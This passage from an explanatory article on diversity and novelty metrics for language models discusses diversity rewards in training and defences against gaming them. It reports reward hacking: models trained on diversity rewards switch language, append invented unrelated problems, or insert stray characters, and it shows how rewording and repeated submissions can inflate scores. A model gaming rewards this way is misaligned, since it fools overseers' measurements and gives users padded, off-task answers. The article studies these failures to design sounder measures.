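|---|---|---|---|---|
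| GENIE | .71 | .93 | 1.01 | .03 |
| Cosine distance between whole texts | .22 | .81 | .67 | .45 |
| Creativity Index | .93 | .97 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| NoveltyBench's grouping program | .30 | .44 | .14 | .69 |

Rewording had a larger effect on NoveltyBench's grouping program than any of the changes in substance did. A system could therefore tell one story ten times in different words and appear to have told several. The program was designed for shorter answers, so this may work less well on them.

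### The noisy TV

Novelty can also mislead a system that explores. Some AI agents get a curiosity reward, which is larger when they fail to predict what they see next. This reward sends them to unfamiliar places, but it also draws them to randomness, which they can't predict. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. The agent then learned to reach the goal far more slowly. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

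Suppose the agent's reward is its prediction error, which in a new corridor is 1 on the first visit and halves with each further visit. The rewards of 1, .5, .25, .125 and so on add up to less than 2. A television that shows black or white at random gives an error of .25 every time, because the best prediction is halfway between the two. From the fourth visit on, the television gives a larger reward than the corridor, and its total reward grows without limit.

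One remedy is to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself. The agent then receives rewards of .5, .25, .125 and so on in the corridor, and zero on average from the television. But it has to estimate this fall from a few noisy observations, so it can mistake a run of lucky guesses for learning.

If a training reward counts unusual word sequences, a language model can always earn it by producing random, meaningless text, just as an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations can earn reward by watching static on a television.

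### Training on a diversity reward

Training on quality alone tends to make a model repeat its favourite answers, so several teams have added a reward for diversity. One of the most successful methods comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier decides which of them are equivalent. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

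reward = quality × diversity

If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two each have a diversity of 1. When quality is multiplied by diversity, a joke with the shared pun and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.6, which is less than the score of one of the other jokes with a quality of 0.7.

The table compares the models before training, after training on quality alone and after training on the product. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers over a standard set of answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, corrected for length. The other two columns come from EQ-Bench's creative writing test and NoveltyBench.

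| Model | Training | Win rate | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality × diversity | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality × diversity | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

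Adding the diversity reward improved all three measures for both models. Li and colleagues did not train on the first two, which makes those gains more convincing, although an AI judge may favor the same qualities as the AI reward model. The gain in distinct answers is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgments as NoveltyBench's grouping program. The models may therefore have learned to produce answers that both classifiers count as different.

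The best evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so a model can't improve its results by giving varied but wrong answers. Li and colleagues used four sets of competition problems released at about the same time as the models, so the models had probably not seen them. A model with four billion parameters solved 23.4% of the problems at the first attempt with the quality reward and 26.9% with the combined reward. The share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

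In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks where to shop for a leather wallet and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a paragraph of reasons the user had asked it to leave out. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. As a side effect, the reward may have encouraged the extra text, since reasons give two answers more ways to differ.

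They also tried a cruder reward, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. In mathematics, the model often gamed it by writing in another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its first-attempt success rate was 22.5%, slightly lower than with no diversity reward.

A measure of meaning can also be gamed in this way. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems and for differences in meaning between its answers. The model learned to solve the problem, which earned the first reward, and then add something irrelevant, which increased the second. For example, after working out that a character had 110 coins, it began an unrelated question about powers of five.

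Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity reward by the answer's similarity to the question, but the model still gamed it. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks took five hours, the model invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The gaming stopped only when a reward model scored the quality of the whole text instead of just the final result.

### Two cities or eleven

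Whether a model can game a diversity score also depends on the formula. Suppose a model gives four answers, and the distance between two answers is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If it gives one idea twice and an opposite idea twice, the average distance over the six pairs is 1.33. Four different ideas, spread as evenly as possible in three dimensions, also average 1.33. A model rewarded for average distance would therefore get the same reward for the two ideas as for the four.

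Chen and colleagues use a determinant instead, which measures the volume that the answers' vectors span:

diversity = log det(L + I)

L is the table of cosines between the answers, and I is a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant is 5 for the two repeated ideas and 12.7 for the four different ones. For each kind of reward, they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and collected 100 answers.

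| Reward | Different cities | Most common city | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo (97) | 94% |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans (48) | 38% |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest (45) | 29% |

With average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers. With the determinant, the answers included many more cities, but seven of the 11 came up only once, so two users would still often get the same advice.

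On other tasks, using the determinant did little harm to quality. The average rating for following instructions rose from 5.65 to 5.92, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 76.8% to 76.3%. In a small check, people rated the answers as at least as varied as the ordinary model's on all 18 prompts. But when Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of I to a tenth, which penalizes near-duplicates more heavily, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96% while the quality rating fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A score based only on diversity would have ranked this version best.

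### Defences and their weaknesses

The most common defence is to reward novelty only in good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a quality threshold for each prompt and gives no diversity reward below it. It also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. For problems with a right answer, *ExTra* (2026) and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reward novelty only in correct solutions, and the latter also caps the reward.

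A correctness check alone would not have stopped the model that wrote about Bobby's dog, because its answer was correct. A cap would have reduced what the model gained. Judging the whole text worked better, but a system can game quality scores too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found stray non-English characters mid-sentence in stories by models trained on a self-verification signal. In the example it prints, the characters replace the number of years a reporter has covered odd events. The model that wrote this story also repeated itself more after training.

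Relevance requirements have a similar limit. They exclude random words but not responses that stay close to the topic without doing the task, as in the dog problem.

Keeping the reference sample secret makes it harder to look up which answers are rare. But answers that are rare in one sample tend to be rare in others from the same population, so a developer could survey 200 people and use their answers instead. Developers can also learn which answers are rare by submitting repeatedly. If a test reports whether each use for a brick earned a point, a developer can check 500 uses with 500 submissions. Reporting only an average over many tasks and limiting the number of submissions would slow this down, but outsiders couldn't check the scoring.

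In training, the reference sample may be the model's own output, which changes over time. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compares solutions with a frozen copy of the model instead, because a changing reference weakens the reward. The same unusual solution could then be rewarded forever, so the method gives extra credit only to solutions that are more unusual than the other correct ones for the same problem.

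New tasks protect against memorised answers and are easy to invent for some tests. A tester can replace the brick with an object that no published study has used. The Divergent Association Task has only one question, so a tester can vary it only by adding a cue word. Each new task needs its own reference sample, ideally of several hundred people, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. New tasks also don't stop a general strategy, since the greedy algorithm can start from any word.

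Using several measures of similarity helps if they have different faults. Schapiro and colleagues averaged three models of word meaning, but the greedy algorithm still scored 94.1 across all of them. GENIE and NoveltyBench's grouping program make a better pair, because rewording a story affects the grouping program but hardly affects GENIE. Taking the lowest score is safer than averaging. If three scores are all .2 and an exploit raises one to .9, the average rises to .43 while the lowest stays at .2. But taking the lowest score penalises an original answer that any one of the measures wrongly scores as unoriginal.

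Keeping one measure out of the reward is particularly useful for trained systems. If the rewarded score rises and the held-out measure does not, the system has probably learned to exploit the score. This check works only if nobody uses the held-out measure to choose between versions of the system, because that would make it a target too.

### Can a quality filter reject the best ideas?

A judge may mistake an unfamiliar idea for a bad one. Suppose ordinary and unusual ideas are equally good, with an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, but the judge takes one point off anything unusual. A threshold of 6 then lets through half of the ordinary ideas and only 16% of the unusual ones. The filter would remove most of the unusual ideas the test was meant to find, and a model trained with it would learn to be conventional.

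It is unclear how often this happens. GENIE ran a scorer trained on people's preferences between stories, and stories edited to have a new plot, setting or perspective scored .33 to .87 standard deviations lower. But stories that had only been reworded scored lower too, by .94, so the more likely reason is that the editing model made the writing worse. Some of the edited stories read as forced.

Dropping the filter would also be a mistake, because most unusual text isn't good, as professional writers found when they judged expressions with unusual wording. A low threshold that removes only nonsense is reasonable. GENIE discards stories that score below 2 out of 5 for coherence, a limit its researchers chose after reading a sample. Testers who need a stricter filter could have people read some of the rejected answers, especially those with the highest novelty scores, and report how many are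 good.
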